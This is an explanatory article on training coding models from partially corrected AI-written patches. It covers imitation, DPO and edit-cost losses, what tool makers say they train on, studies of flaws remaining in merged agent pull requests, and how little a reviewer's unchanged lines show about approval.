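# Partially corrected AI patches as preferred examples in training coding models

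## How a corrected AI patch becomes a training example

A partially corrected AI patch is a code change that an AI system wrote and a project accepted after a person fixed only some of its mistakes. It leaves a record of the request, the AI's version, and the version the project kept. Companies that train coding models can use this record as training data, which then includes the unfixed mistakes.

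### From patch to merge

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read a project's files, run commands and tests, and edit code. When someone gives it a task in plain language, it produces a patch, which is a set of lines to add to the project's code and lines to remove. Many teams keep the shared copy of their code in a repository and don't let people or agents change it directly. Instead, the agent or the developer running it opens a pull request, which is a proposal to apply the patch, usually on a web page where colleagues can comment line by line.

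A reviewer then reads the patch, often alongside the results of automated tests. The reviewer can ask the agent for another attempt, edit the lines by hand, or approve the patch, and any corrections go into the same pull request. Someone merges it when the reviewer is satisfied or has run out of time. The changed code then becomes part of the shared copy that everyone else on the project builds on.

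The *agent patch* is the change as the agent first proposed it, and the *merged version* is the change as it entered the project, after any corrections. A *partially corrected patch* is a merged version that fixes at least one flaw in the agent patch and keeps at least one other. A *remaining flaw* is one present in both versions. A *follow-up fix* is a separate change that repairs a remaining flaw after the merge.

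The training example keeps only three items from this history: the task $x$ (including whatever code the agent could see), the agent patch $y_0$ and the merged version $y_1$. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three-part record for writing assistants and coding agents, and treats an untouched response as an "empty edit", with $y_1 = y_0$. The bare record omits the reviewer's comments, intermediate attempts, test results and any follow-up fix, and it does not show which lines of $y_1$ the reviewer examined.

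### The page example

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns one page of an owner's rows from a small database table, with pages numbered from 1. The agent proposes this Python code:

```python
def get_page(db, owner, page, size):
    query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + owner + "' ORDER BY id"
    start = page * size
    rows = db.execute(query).fetchall()
    return rows[start:start + size + 1]
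```

It has four flaws. The first, called the *query flaw* here, is that the opening line of the body pastes the owner's name directly into an SQL database query. A name like O'Brien makes the query fail because the apostrophe ends the quoted name too early. Worse, a visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name receives everybody's rows. Programmers call this an SQL injection, and the usual fix is to put a placeholder in the query and pass the name separately.

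The next line has the *page-number flaw*. Pages are numbered from 1 but Python numbers list positions from 0, so with ten rows to a page, a request for page 1 sets `start` to 10 and skips the first ten rows. The last line has the *extra-row flaw*. A Python slice excludes its end position, so `rows[start:start + size]` would already hold the right number of rows, and the `+ 1` adds one too many. The *missing check* is that the function doesn't reject page numbers below 1.

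The reviewer tries the function, sees that page 1 begins in the wrong place, and changes the second line of the body:

```diff
-    start = page * size
+    start = (page - 1) * size
```

The reviewer then merges the patch. Page 1 now begins with the right row, but it holds eleven rows, and the eleventh appears again at the top of page 2. The query is still open to injection. The repair also changes the effect of the missing check. In the agent patch, a request for page 0 happened to return the first rows of the table. In the merged version, `start` becomes −10, Python counts backwards from the end of the list, and an owner with a hundred rows gets an empty page.

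Three of the four flaws remain. The query flaw is before the edited line and the extra-row flaw is after it, while the missing check has no line because the agent never wrote it. These positions matter because a language model generates code from beginning to end, basing each piece on what comes before it.

### Three uses of one record

Misra and colleagues observe that such a record supports three types of training that researchers usually study separately. A developer can train the model to copy $y_1$, to prefer $y_1$ to $y_0$, or to reduce the size of the reviewer's edit.

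Copying is the simplest. Its usual form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts a model so that it assigns a higher probability to a given example. For one record the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_{1,t} \mid x, y_{1,<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes exactly $y_1$ when given the task $x$. The model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. $T$ is the number of tokens in the merged version, $y_{1,t}$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{1,<t}$ is everything before that position. Training averages this loss over many records. The formula contains neither the agent patch $y_0$ nor any term for the reviewer, so the tokens that paste the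 owner's name into the query count the same in the sum as the tokens of the repair. An *imitation loss* is any objective that raises the probability of every token of an example in this way.

Misra and colleagues note that a user may only partly improve a response, so copying the edited version can lead to poor behaviour. The edit still suggests that the user preferred the new version to the old one, and a *preference loss* uses only that comparison.

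To turn comparisons into training, one needs a rule that connects the quality of two versions to the chance that a person prefers one of them. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which bears the names of the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_0)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ for the task $x$. The score $r(x,y)$, called the reward, measures how good version $y$ is, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two versions have equal scores, the probability is one half. If $y_1$ scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it.

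Nobody observes these scores directly. One approach trains a separate reward model to estimate them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) manages without one, by reading the scores off the language model itself. The derivation begins from a compromise: find the model with the highest average reward, but charge it for drifting away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before training. The charge is a positive constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best model under this compromise has a known form:

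$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is awkward to compute, since it involves a sum over every possible patch. But it depends only on the task and is therefore the same for $y_1$ and $y_0$, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from the other. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm of the preference probability yields the DPO loss:

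$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction divides a version's current probability by its probability before training. When training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the merged version and halves that of the agent patch, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss falls whenever the probability of $y_1$ rises relative to that of $y_0$, regardless of the quality of $y_1$.

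Misra and colleagues point out that in the pairs DPO usually works with, the reference model writes both versions independently and someone then picks the better one. When a pair comes from a correction, the model writes only $y_0$, and $y_1$ is the same text with some of it changed. In the page example, the two versions differ in only half a dozen characters.

The remaining use, cost, depends on how much the reviewer had to change. Misra and colleagues measure this by the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, counted in fragments of words. They train a second model to predict the cost of a response, then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make low-cost responses more likely. The reviewer's edit to the page function has a cost of 6 when counted in characters. If the reviewer had merged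 the agent's patch unchanged, with all four flaws, the cost would have been 0. Flaws that the reviewer overlooks therefore add nothing to the cost, and the same patch gets a higher cost when the reviewer fixes more of its flaws.

### What makers of coding tools say they train on

Several companies now say that they train on what developers do with AI-written code. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from individual Copilot plans to train models unless the user opts out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Business and enterprise plans are exempt. The accompanying announcement lists "Outputs accepted or modified by you" among the data GitHub may use, which comes close to describing the pair $y_0$, $y_1$. It does not specify whether the modified output is used as an example to imitate, as the preferred side of a comparison, or in some other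 way.

JetBrains, which makes programming editors, has a similar scheme. According to *Better AI Depends on Better Data* (2025), it trains its own models on data that include edit history and developers' exchanges with AI features. Sharing is on by default for free non-commercial licences and needs consent otherwise. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), people on consumer plans choose whether their chats and coding sessions, including those with the agent Claude Code, are used for training, but the company does not single out accepted or corrected code.

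Cursor publishes more about its methods. SpaceX bought its AI code editor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). For the editor's feature that suggests the next few lines, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an illustrative reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one. The actual reward is more complicated and depends on the suggestion's size, among other things. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses to its coding agent into rewards and releases a new version of the model as often as every five hours. In their test, the rate at which the agent's edits persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%.

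GitHub tracks something comparable for Copilot's code completions. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub first optimized for acceptance alone, found that this could favour short and simple suggestions, and then also began to optimize for "accepted and retained characters", the part of a suggestion that survives in the developer's code. This is a clear improvement for completions that people accept and then delete, but it does little about remaining flaws. The reviewer of the page function inserted six characters and deleted none, so every character the agent wrote survived, and a plain count of retained characters would give the patch the highest score even though it contained an SQL injection vulnerability. GitHub also runs generated code against tests before release, which catches some of the flaws that developers miss.

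GitHub first trained its model for predicting a developer's next edit directly on reviewed changes from the company's internal pull requests. The model performed worse than an ordinary language model without the extra training. It was too cautious and often suggested nothing. GitHub blamed the data, which showed only the final state of each change, omitted the order of the edits and the attempts that developers abandoned, and included almost no cases where the right move was to leave the code alone. This result is a warning about using pull requests as training material, but it comes from a task that depends on watching someone type. It doesn't show whether the model picked up bugs that the reviewers had missed.

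Zed, another editor company, mostly avoids the problem by not training its model to copy developers. Zed (2025) built the first version of its edit-prediction model with SFT on about 400 examples, followed by DPO on about 150 more to teach the model which edits to avoid. For the second version, Zed states that "we don't train on what users actually write". Instead, it shows a larger model the developer's code and recent edits, and trains the small model on the larger model's predictions.

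Of these companies, Zed comes closest to discussing a flawed $y_1$, in an experiment that Kunkle (2026) describes in *How We Built Zeta2*. The editor waits until nobody has touched a stretch of code for ten seconds and saves the result as "settled data". Kunkle calls these data very noisy, since the developer may have changed plans or let an agent rewrite everything. Zed therefore has its own model make about fifty predictions from the original starting point and generally trains on the one closest to the settled code. This filters out changes of plan but not mistakes that the model and the developer share, because a shared mistake brings the prediction closer to the settled code.

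None of the companies in these accounts describes how it treats partial corrections, and most of the accounts concern suggestions of a few lines inside an editor. Merging is more deliberate than pressing a key or pausing for ten seconds, so a merged version is probably better evidence of approval than most of the data above. But the merge records approval of the whole change, including its three remaining flaws.

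The model that wrote $y_0$ already had some tendency to paste names into queries, add the extra row and leave out the check. To find out whether training on $y_1$ teaches those three flaws, we therefore need to compare how often the model makes each mistake on similar tasks before and after training. Each rate could rise, fall or stay the same. The result may differ between training the model to copy $y_1$ and training it to prefer $y_1$ to $y_0$, and between a bad line that appears in both versions and a check that is missing from both.

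## How often flaws remain in merged AI patches

Real patches, unlike the page example, don't come with a complete list of their flaws, so researchers count signs of flaws: repairs after the merge, warnings from analysis tools, and changes made before merging. Most of these studies use a public dataset of GitHub pull requests by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). The evidence therefore comes from real code, but mostly from popular public projects in 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so today's rates may be different.

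### Repairs after the merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that repaired any of 6,774 merged agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). A later pull request counted as a candidate fix if it merged into the same repository within 30 days, AIDev classified it as a fix, and it changed at least one of the same files, excluding files that change all the time, such as changelogs. Of the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had a candidate fix.

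Frequently edited files get fixed for many reasons, so many candidates were unrelated to the earlier patch. Two of the researchers read 50 pairs of pull requests and judged whether the later one fixed something specific that the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the remaining pairs. One researcher checked a sample of its classifications and confirmed 54 of the 60 pairs in the sample that the model had labeled as direct fixes. This left 203 agent merges, or 4.5%, with a verified follow-up fix. Adjusting for the model's errors lowers the figure to 4.1%.

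The share of merges that contain a flaw must be higher than this, because a flaw is counted only if someone notices it and repairs it within 30 days, in a pull request that AIDev labels as a fix and that touches the same file. The extra-row flaw in the page example might well be counted, since users would notice the repeated row. The query flaw could go unnoticed for years, until someone enters a name with an apostrophe. If a developer replaced the whole function during a larger rewrite, every flaw in it would disappear without a follow-up fix. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, which is useful for anyone considering waiting before training on a merge.

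Human patches also need repairs, with 2.34% of human merges having a verified fix, compared with 3.68% of agent merges over the same period. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merges within the same repositories, the odds of a fix (the chance of a fix divided by the chance of none) were 1.62 times as high for agents. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the gap could be small.

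Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found no such gap. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from Python projects. Their software searched for commits (saved sets of changes) with words like "bug" or "fix" in the message, then traced the repaired lines to the commit that had last changed them before the fix. By this measure, agents introduced bugs about as often as people did, or slightly less often.

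The tracing is unreliable, though. In an earlier evaluation that they cite, only 39% of the commits that this software identified as the cause of a bug had really caused one, and it missed a third of those that had. Errors this frequent in both groups tend to hide a real difference. The method also has trouble with repairs that only add lines, such as a missing check, because there is no old line to trace. The verified follow-up fixes are better evidence, but for training the comparison with people is secondary, because a model that copies a merged patch copies its flaws whether or not a person would have made fewer.

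### New warnings from an analysis tool

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) collected 1,210 merged agent pull requests meant to fix bugs in Python projects. For each one, they ran SonarQube, which checks code against a list of rules without executing it, on the project before and after the merge. By their counts, 190 of the pull requests (15.7%) introduced at least one new warning, for a total of 1,190 new warnings.

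Most of these were minor from a user's point of view. SonarQube classed 1,059 as "code smells", which are signs that code will be hard to maintain, such as text repeated in several places or an overly complicated function. Another 83 were "security hotspots", which may be harmless but which a person should check. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube rated 41 of them blockers, its highest severity level. The most common bug was a call to a function with the wrong number of arguments (23 cases), which normally makes a Python program stop with an error when it reaches that line.

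Cursor's pull requests averaged 8.3 new warnings and Codex's 0.5, although a single Cursor pull request accounted for 233. Larger patches had more warnings, and the differences between agents mostly disappeared when the researchers counted warnings per thousand changed lines, though Cursor's rate was still somewhat higher. A company that trains on merged code would probably gain more from checking large patches more carefully than from favouring one agent's patches. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people's bug fixes would have done better.

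The true share of patches with flaws could be higher or lower than 15.7%. Some projects wouldn't consider a repeated piece of text a flaw. But SonarQube would miss the extra-row flaw, because it has no rule about how many rows belong on a page. It also reported no vulnerabilities in any of the 1,210 pull requests. This is weak evidence that there were none, since the researchers used the free edition and warn that its results may not fully reflect the risk in production.

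### How many patches anyone revises or reviews

Many agent patches are merged exactly as the agent wrote them. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Of the 475 that were merged, 54.9% had a single commit, meaning that the record shows no change after the first submission. The figure for comparable human pull requests was 58.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports a median of one commit across 31,268 closed agent pull requests, compared with two for human pull requests.

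An unchanged patch can still serve as an example to copy, flaws included, but it gives a preference loss nothing to compare.

The other 214 merged pull requests in the Claude Code sample had further commits between the first submission and the merge, which Watanabe and colleagues read. In 102 of them, or about 21% of all the merged pull requests, these commits included a bug fix. The next most common changes were to documentation, structure and style. The 102 pull requests with bug fixes are the most obvious places to look for partially corrected patches. The count is rough, because a later commit may fix a bug that an earlier revision introduced, and corrections a developer makes to the agent's code before the first commit leave no trace.

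Other studies report lower figures, largely because they count something narrower. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) counts only commits that developers added after the agent's work. It classes the most active fifth of developers in their projects as core and everyone else as peripheral. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a manual check of 364 merged pull requests for signs that a reviewer had taken part. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counts reviews rather than revisions, and includes pull requests that never merged.

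| Study | Agent pull requests | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 475 merged, Claude Code only | Any commit after the first, by anyone | 45.1% |
| Cynthia, Das and Roy | 6,819 merged, four agents | A later commit by a developer | 28.3% (core), 23.5% (peripheral) |
| Peralta and colleagues | 364 merged, five agents | Reviewer feedback that led to a revision, or a reviewer's own commit | 15.4% |
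| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 merged or not, five agents | Any visible review by a person | 15.9% |
| Duma and colleagues | 9,616 of these, in projects that also supplied human pull requests | Any visible review by a person | 30.1% |

The review rate depends as much on the mix of agents as on the definition of review. In the sample that Peralta and colleagues read, reviewers took part in 29 of 49 Copilot merges but only 1 of 167 Codex merges. Codex made up nearly half of the sample, which lowered the average. The choice of projects also affects the rate, as the last two rows show. In projects that supplied both agent and human pull requests, people visibly reviewed 30.1% of the agent ones and 30.8% of the human ones, so the low overall rate seems to come partly from projects that record little review of any pull requests.

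Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61.4% of the agent pull requests in their full sample, and only AI reviewers for about another 23%. These figures understate how often people look at patches, because a patch that a maintainer reads carefully and merges without commenting would count as having no review. Peralta and colleagues may overstate human review. They describe 9,799 pull requests as "human-reviewed" after removing those that only bots had reviewed, but the label seems to include many on which nobody commented. Sparse comments are normal. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request, whether by an agent or a person, had no comment on any line of code.

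Automated tests may not make up for the lack of review. Cynthia, Das and Roy found that peripheral developers merged 19.1% of their agent pull requests without running any automated checks, compared with 11.2% for core developers.

### Who writes the corrections

An agent often writes the correction to a patch, so a revised patch is not necessarily "human-corrected". In the Claude Code sample, 88 of the 214 revised pull requests listed Claude as a co-author of at least one later commit. Peralta and colleagues found 56 merges in which a reviewer had visibly taken part. In half of them the reviewer committed changes directly, and in the other half the reviewer gave feedback and the agent made all the revisions.

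Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also counted who wrote the commits in merged pull requests. For the four agents that mark their commits, 54.1% of merged pull requests contained only agent commits. This too is a minimum, because unmarked agent commits count as human. The count excludes Codex because it commits under the developer's name and marks fewer than 2% of its commits.

This casts some doubt on Cynthia, Das and Roy's count of developer commits, since they attributed every commit without an agent's mark to a developer. Their paper also gives a total of 1,653 modified pull requests, which yields the percentages in the table, but its description of the method gives 4,339.

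After a patch was merged, the agent that wrote it also opened 69.6% of the verified follow-up fixes, and people opened 27.4%.

In the page example, the record is the same whether the reviewer typed the six characters or wrote "page 1 starts in the wrong place" and let the agent type them. Either way, a person noticed the flaw and wanted it fixed. But an AI reviewer may have raised the problem and an agent may have fixed it. In that case, $y_1$ is a model's second attempt, and the pair doesn't show that any person preferred it to the first.

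Even a pull request's approval may not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial software startup where Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions through one personal GitHub account. Over the last few weeks of the study, that account approved 86 pull requests by others, and an agent session submitted every approval. Manji had made some of the decisions and left others to the agent, but nobody recorded which were which. GitHub showed them all as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

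This is one small company, and its habits may be unusual. However, the limitation applies to GitHub records generally, because GitHub stores which account approved a change, not who made the decision. Anyone building a training set from such records can safely label a patch "revised before merging", but would need further evidence, such as the reviewer's comments or the agent's session logs, to label it "human-corrected".

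### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how often a patch that someone corrected before the merge still contains another of the agent's flaws, although this rate matters most for training on partially corrected patches. The 4.5% and 15.7% figures both mix corrected patches with untouched ones, and the rate for corrected patches alone could be higher or lower. It could be lower because someone has already removed at least one flaw from each corrected patch, or higher because patches that needed correcting may have had more flaws to begin with.

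The SonarQube study came close to a suitable design by comparing the project before the patch with the project after the merge. Running SonarQube a third time, on the agent's first version, would have shown which warnings the revisions removed and which they left. SonarQube would still miss flaws it has no rule for, so a full answer also requires people to read the first and merged versions.

The nearest thing to evidence is a comparison that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues made between agent merges in the same repository, adjusted for the number of files. A merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified follow-up fix. Most revisions are far smaller than that. In the Claude Code sample, a revised pull request typically had two commits after the first, making three in all. The statistical model uses the logarithm of one plus the number of commits, so going from one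 commit to three multiplies the odds by

$$6.1^{\log_{10}\frac{1+3}{1+1}} \approx 1.7$$

Difficult tasks probably lead to both more commits and more repairs, so the link between the two doesn't show that revising a patch makes it worse. Some of the commits are also the agent's own work from before anyone had looked at it. The link appears only within repositories; across the whole sample, merges with and without a later fix had almost the same number of commits. Still, the link doesn't support the idea that a revised patch is free of flaws.

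Even a direct count of follow-up fixes on corrected patches would not exactly measure how often the agent's flaws remain, because some fixes would repair damage done by the correction. In the page example, a follow-up fix that added the missing check would repair the agent's omission, but a user might have complained only because the reviewer's edit left page 0 empty.

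## What a reviewer's unchanged lines show

The reviewer of the page function changed one line and left the others alone. We can conclude that the reviewer approved of the other lines only if they read those lines, were able to recognise a flaw in them, were willing to fix any flaw they recognised, and judged the code by the standard that we want the model to learn. Any of these conditions can fail, and we can't tell from the merged code whether one did.

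### Four reasons for leaving a flaw

A reviewer can leave a flaw because they judged it acceptable, didn't notice it, postponed the repair, or thought it was outside the task. For example, they might not add the missing check for page numbers below 1 because they know that the only web page calling the function never requests page 0, and consider the check redundant. They might also have never thought about page 0, planned to add the check next week, or believed that another team was responsible for validating input.

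A reviewer who leaves a flaw unchanged has approved of it only if they judged it acceptable, and even then the approval may apply only to this project. If the calling page already rejects bad page numbers, the function is fit to ship, but it may not be a good training example, because a model trained on it gets the code without the reviewer's knowledge of the calling page. The model could then leave out the check in a program where anyone can type a page number into the address bar.

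Reviewers do rely on other code in this way. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked developers to review Java code that didn't check whether its inputs were null, Java's marker for "no value". Only 2 of the 17 who got no hint found the planted bug. Some of the others said they generally don't look for this problem because they assume the calling code passes something valid.

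Some reviewers also treat security as someone else's job. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, showed developers a security flaw they had missed and asked why. Three said that finding it was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". This reason overlaps with not noticing, since people who leave security to others are less likely to look for flaws. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a few developers had suspected a flaw but weren't confident enough to report it, so they had neither approved the code nor postponed fixing it. People gave all these explanations after learning what they had missed, so the explanations may not be accurate.

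These experiments can't show how often reviewers postpone repairs, because no participant had a project to maintain or a deadline to meet. Reviewers on real projects do seem to be under pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. That gives them a reason to read faster and put off repairs, although the survey did not measure whether they miss more flaws as a result.

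### What reviewers miss

In the experiment closest to the page example, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 2021) gave 146 developers a Java change to review and didn't mention security. For 80 of them, the change pasted an employee's ID directly into an SQL query, which is almost exactly the query flaw, and 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 reviewed a version that accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number. This resembles the missing check, and only 14 (21%) found it.

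The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the unchecked quantity. These developers could recognise the flaw but hadn't been looking for it. Even after the hint, 15 people missed the SQL injection and 45 missed the unchecked quantity. The most common explanation for missing the injection was a lack of knowledge or experience. Overall, most reviewers could recognise an SQL injection, but only about a third showed that they could recognise the unchecked quantity.

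What reviewers find also depends on what they are asked to look for. In the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues planted two vulnerabilities in one change: an error message that wrote a user's password to a log file, and an outdated method of scrambling passwords. Of 33 developers who received no special instructions, 1 found the password in the log and 7 found the outdated method. Of 41 who were told to focus on security, 19 found the first and 25 found the second. Adding a security checklist did not improve the results further. We therefore have more reason to trust the queries that reviewers leave unchanged if their project asks them to check security.

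The order of the files in a change can matter too. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, planted two ordinary bugs in the first and last of five files and had 106 developers review them. One bug was a condition that left out a borderline case. Developers found it in 34 of 56 reviews when its file came first and in 18 of 50 when it came last. The other was a missing `break` statement, for which the order made no clear difference. On average, the first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The page function is too short for this to matter much, but agents often change several files, and a reviewer may have checked the last one less carefully for flaws.

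Reviewers miss bugs in real projects as well. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research on Mozilla in which 54% of reviews failed to identify bugs in approved commits. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) collected 187 missed bugs from 173 pull requests in 77 projects. Neither figure measures how likely a reviewer is to notice a particular flaw. Researchers plant flaws in experiments to measure that, because they have to know every place where the flaw occurs.

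The detection rates above may not carry over directly to agent patches. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar Java code that researchers had written, and the researchers excluded people who barely tried. Reviewers of agent patches know their projects better and have more at stake, but they are often in a hurry, and nobody excludes careless reviewers.

### How much evidence silence provides

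An unchanged line is still some evidence that the code is sound, because a reviewer would have changed some of the flawed ones. Suppose that 30% of an agent's patches have a certain flaw, reviewers notice it half the time, and they fix 80% of the flaws they notice. Of 100 patches, 30 have the flaw. Reviewers notice it in 15 and fix it in 12, so 18 flawed patches remain, along with the 70 that never had the flaw. Among the 88 patches that nobody changed, the chance of the flaw is

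$$\frac{18}{88} \approx 20\%$$

The chance of a flaw was 30% before the review, so the lack of a correction lowers it by about a third. If reviewers notice the flaw only 10% of the time, they fix it in an average of 2.4 patches out of 100, and the chance that an uncorrected patch has the flaw is 27.6/97.6, or about 28%. In that case, the lack of a correction is almost no evidence that the flaw is absent.

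In general, if $p$ is the share of patches with the flaw, $n$ the chance that a reviewer notices it and $f$ the chance that they fix it once noticed, then

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{unchanged}) = \frac{p\,(1 - nf)}{1 - p\,nf}$$

If reviewers change the relevant code only to fix the flaw, then finding it unchanged multiplies the odds of a flaw by $1 - nf$, where $n$ is the chance that a reviewer notices the flaw and $f$ is the chance that they fix it once they notice. Unchanged code is therefore strong evidence that the flaw is absent only when reviewers reliably notice and fix it. Even if they noticed every case but fixed only 80%, about 8% of the unchanged patches would have the flaw.

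In the example, when reviewers notice half of the flaws, they can have approved of at most one in six of those that remain. Of the 18 patches that are still flawed, 15 have flaws the reviewers didn't notice. They noticed the flaw in the other 3 and left it, whether because they found it acceptable, postponed fixing it or thought it outside the task. When reviewers notice only 10% of the flaws, the maximum is about 2%.

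The table uses the detection rates from the two experiments on security flaws and keeps the assumptions that 30% of patches start with the flaw and that reviewers fix 80% of what they notice.

| Flaw | Instructions to reviewers | Experiment | Noticed | Chance that an unchanged patch has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | None on security | Braz and colleagues, 2021 | 65% | 17% |
| Unchecked quantity | None on security | Braz and colleagues, 2021 | 21% | 26% |
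| Password in a log | None on security | Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 3% | 29% |
| Password in a log | Focus on security | Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 46% | 21% |
| Outdated scrambling method | None on security | Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 21% | 26% |
| Outdated scrambling method | Focus on security | Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 61% | 18% |

These figures apply only if someone read the patch, which is often uncertain for agent pull requests. If reviewers read only half of the patches, they would notice an SQL injection about 33% of the time instead of 65%, and the chance that an unchanged patch contains one would rise from 17% to 24%.

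### Whether one fix makes the other lines safer

In a partially corrected patch, the reviewer has fixed at least one flaw. This could be evidence that the rest of the patch is sound, since careful reviewers find more flaws. But if finding one flaw makes people more likely to miss the next, it could instead be evidence that flaws remain.

Radiologists have worried about the second possibility since the 1960s. They called it "satisfaction of search" because they thought someone who finds one abnormality in an X-ray feels satisfied and stops looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke et al., 2021) reviews the research and finds only mixed support for this explanation. In one study, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. In another, they had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. People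 may instead miss the second target because the first is still taking up their attention or memory, or because they have started looking for more of the same kind. Misses are more common when the two targets are dissimilar, so a reviewer who finds the page-number flaw may be more likely to miss the query flaw, which looks nothing like it.

The effect is probably smaller than many of these studies suggest. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) showed that the usual calculation can produce the effect even when none exists. Researchers typically compare how often people find target A when it is alone with how often they find it after target B. The second rate leaves out the cases where people found A first, which tend to be those where A was easy to see. In the paper's example, people find A 65% of the time when it is alone,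 and finding B doesn't change how well they search, yet the usual calculation gives about 60% for A after B. When Becker and colleagues corrected for this, the effect disappeared from two of their own experiments and shrank but remained in a third data set, from other researchers.

Experiments on code review have not clearly shown that finding one bug makes a reviewer more or less likely to find another. In the five-file experiment, 26 of the 52 developers (50%) who found the borderline-case bug also found the missing `break`, compared with 24 of the 54 (44%) who missed the first bug. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.6 to 2.7, so a moderate effect either way is still possible. In 2021, Braz and colleagues planted an ordinary bug next to each vulnerability and found no significant link between finding one and finding the other, though some participants said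 they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Spadini and colleagues also found that developers who had found one bug were no more or less likely to find another.

A fix is probably more informative in practice than in these experiments. The researchers excluded people who skimmed the code, but one fix would predict another mainly because some reviewers read the patch and others don't. If reviewers read only half of all patches, a fix can show that someone read that patch. Under the same assumptions as before, a fix then lowers the chance of a remaining SQL injection from 24% to 17%. The chance of a remaining unchecked quantity falls only from 28% to 26%, because most people miss that flaw even when they read the code.

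These reductions assume that whoever made the fix read the rest of the patch. The reviewer of the page function found the page-number flaw by running the function and looking at the result, which doesn't require reading the query.

### Changed lines have labels and unchanged lines don't

Machine learning researchers call learning from data like this *positive-unlabelled learning*. Some examples of the thing we are looking for have labels, and everything else has none. Medical records are a common example. Patients with a diagnosis have the disease, but patients without one may be healthy or may never have been tested, so it would be a mistake to label them all healthy.

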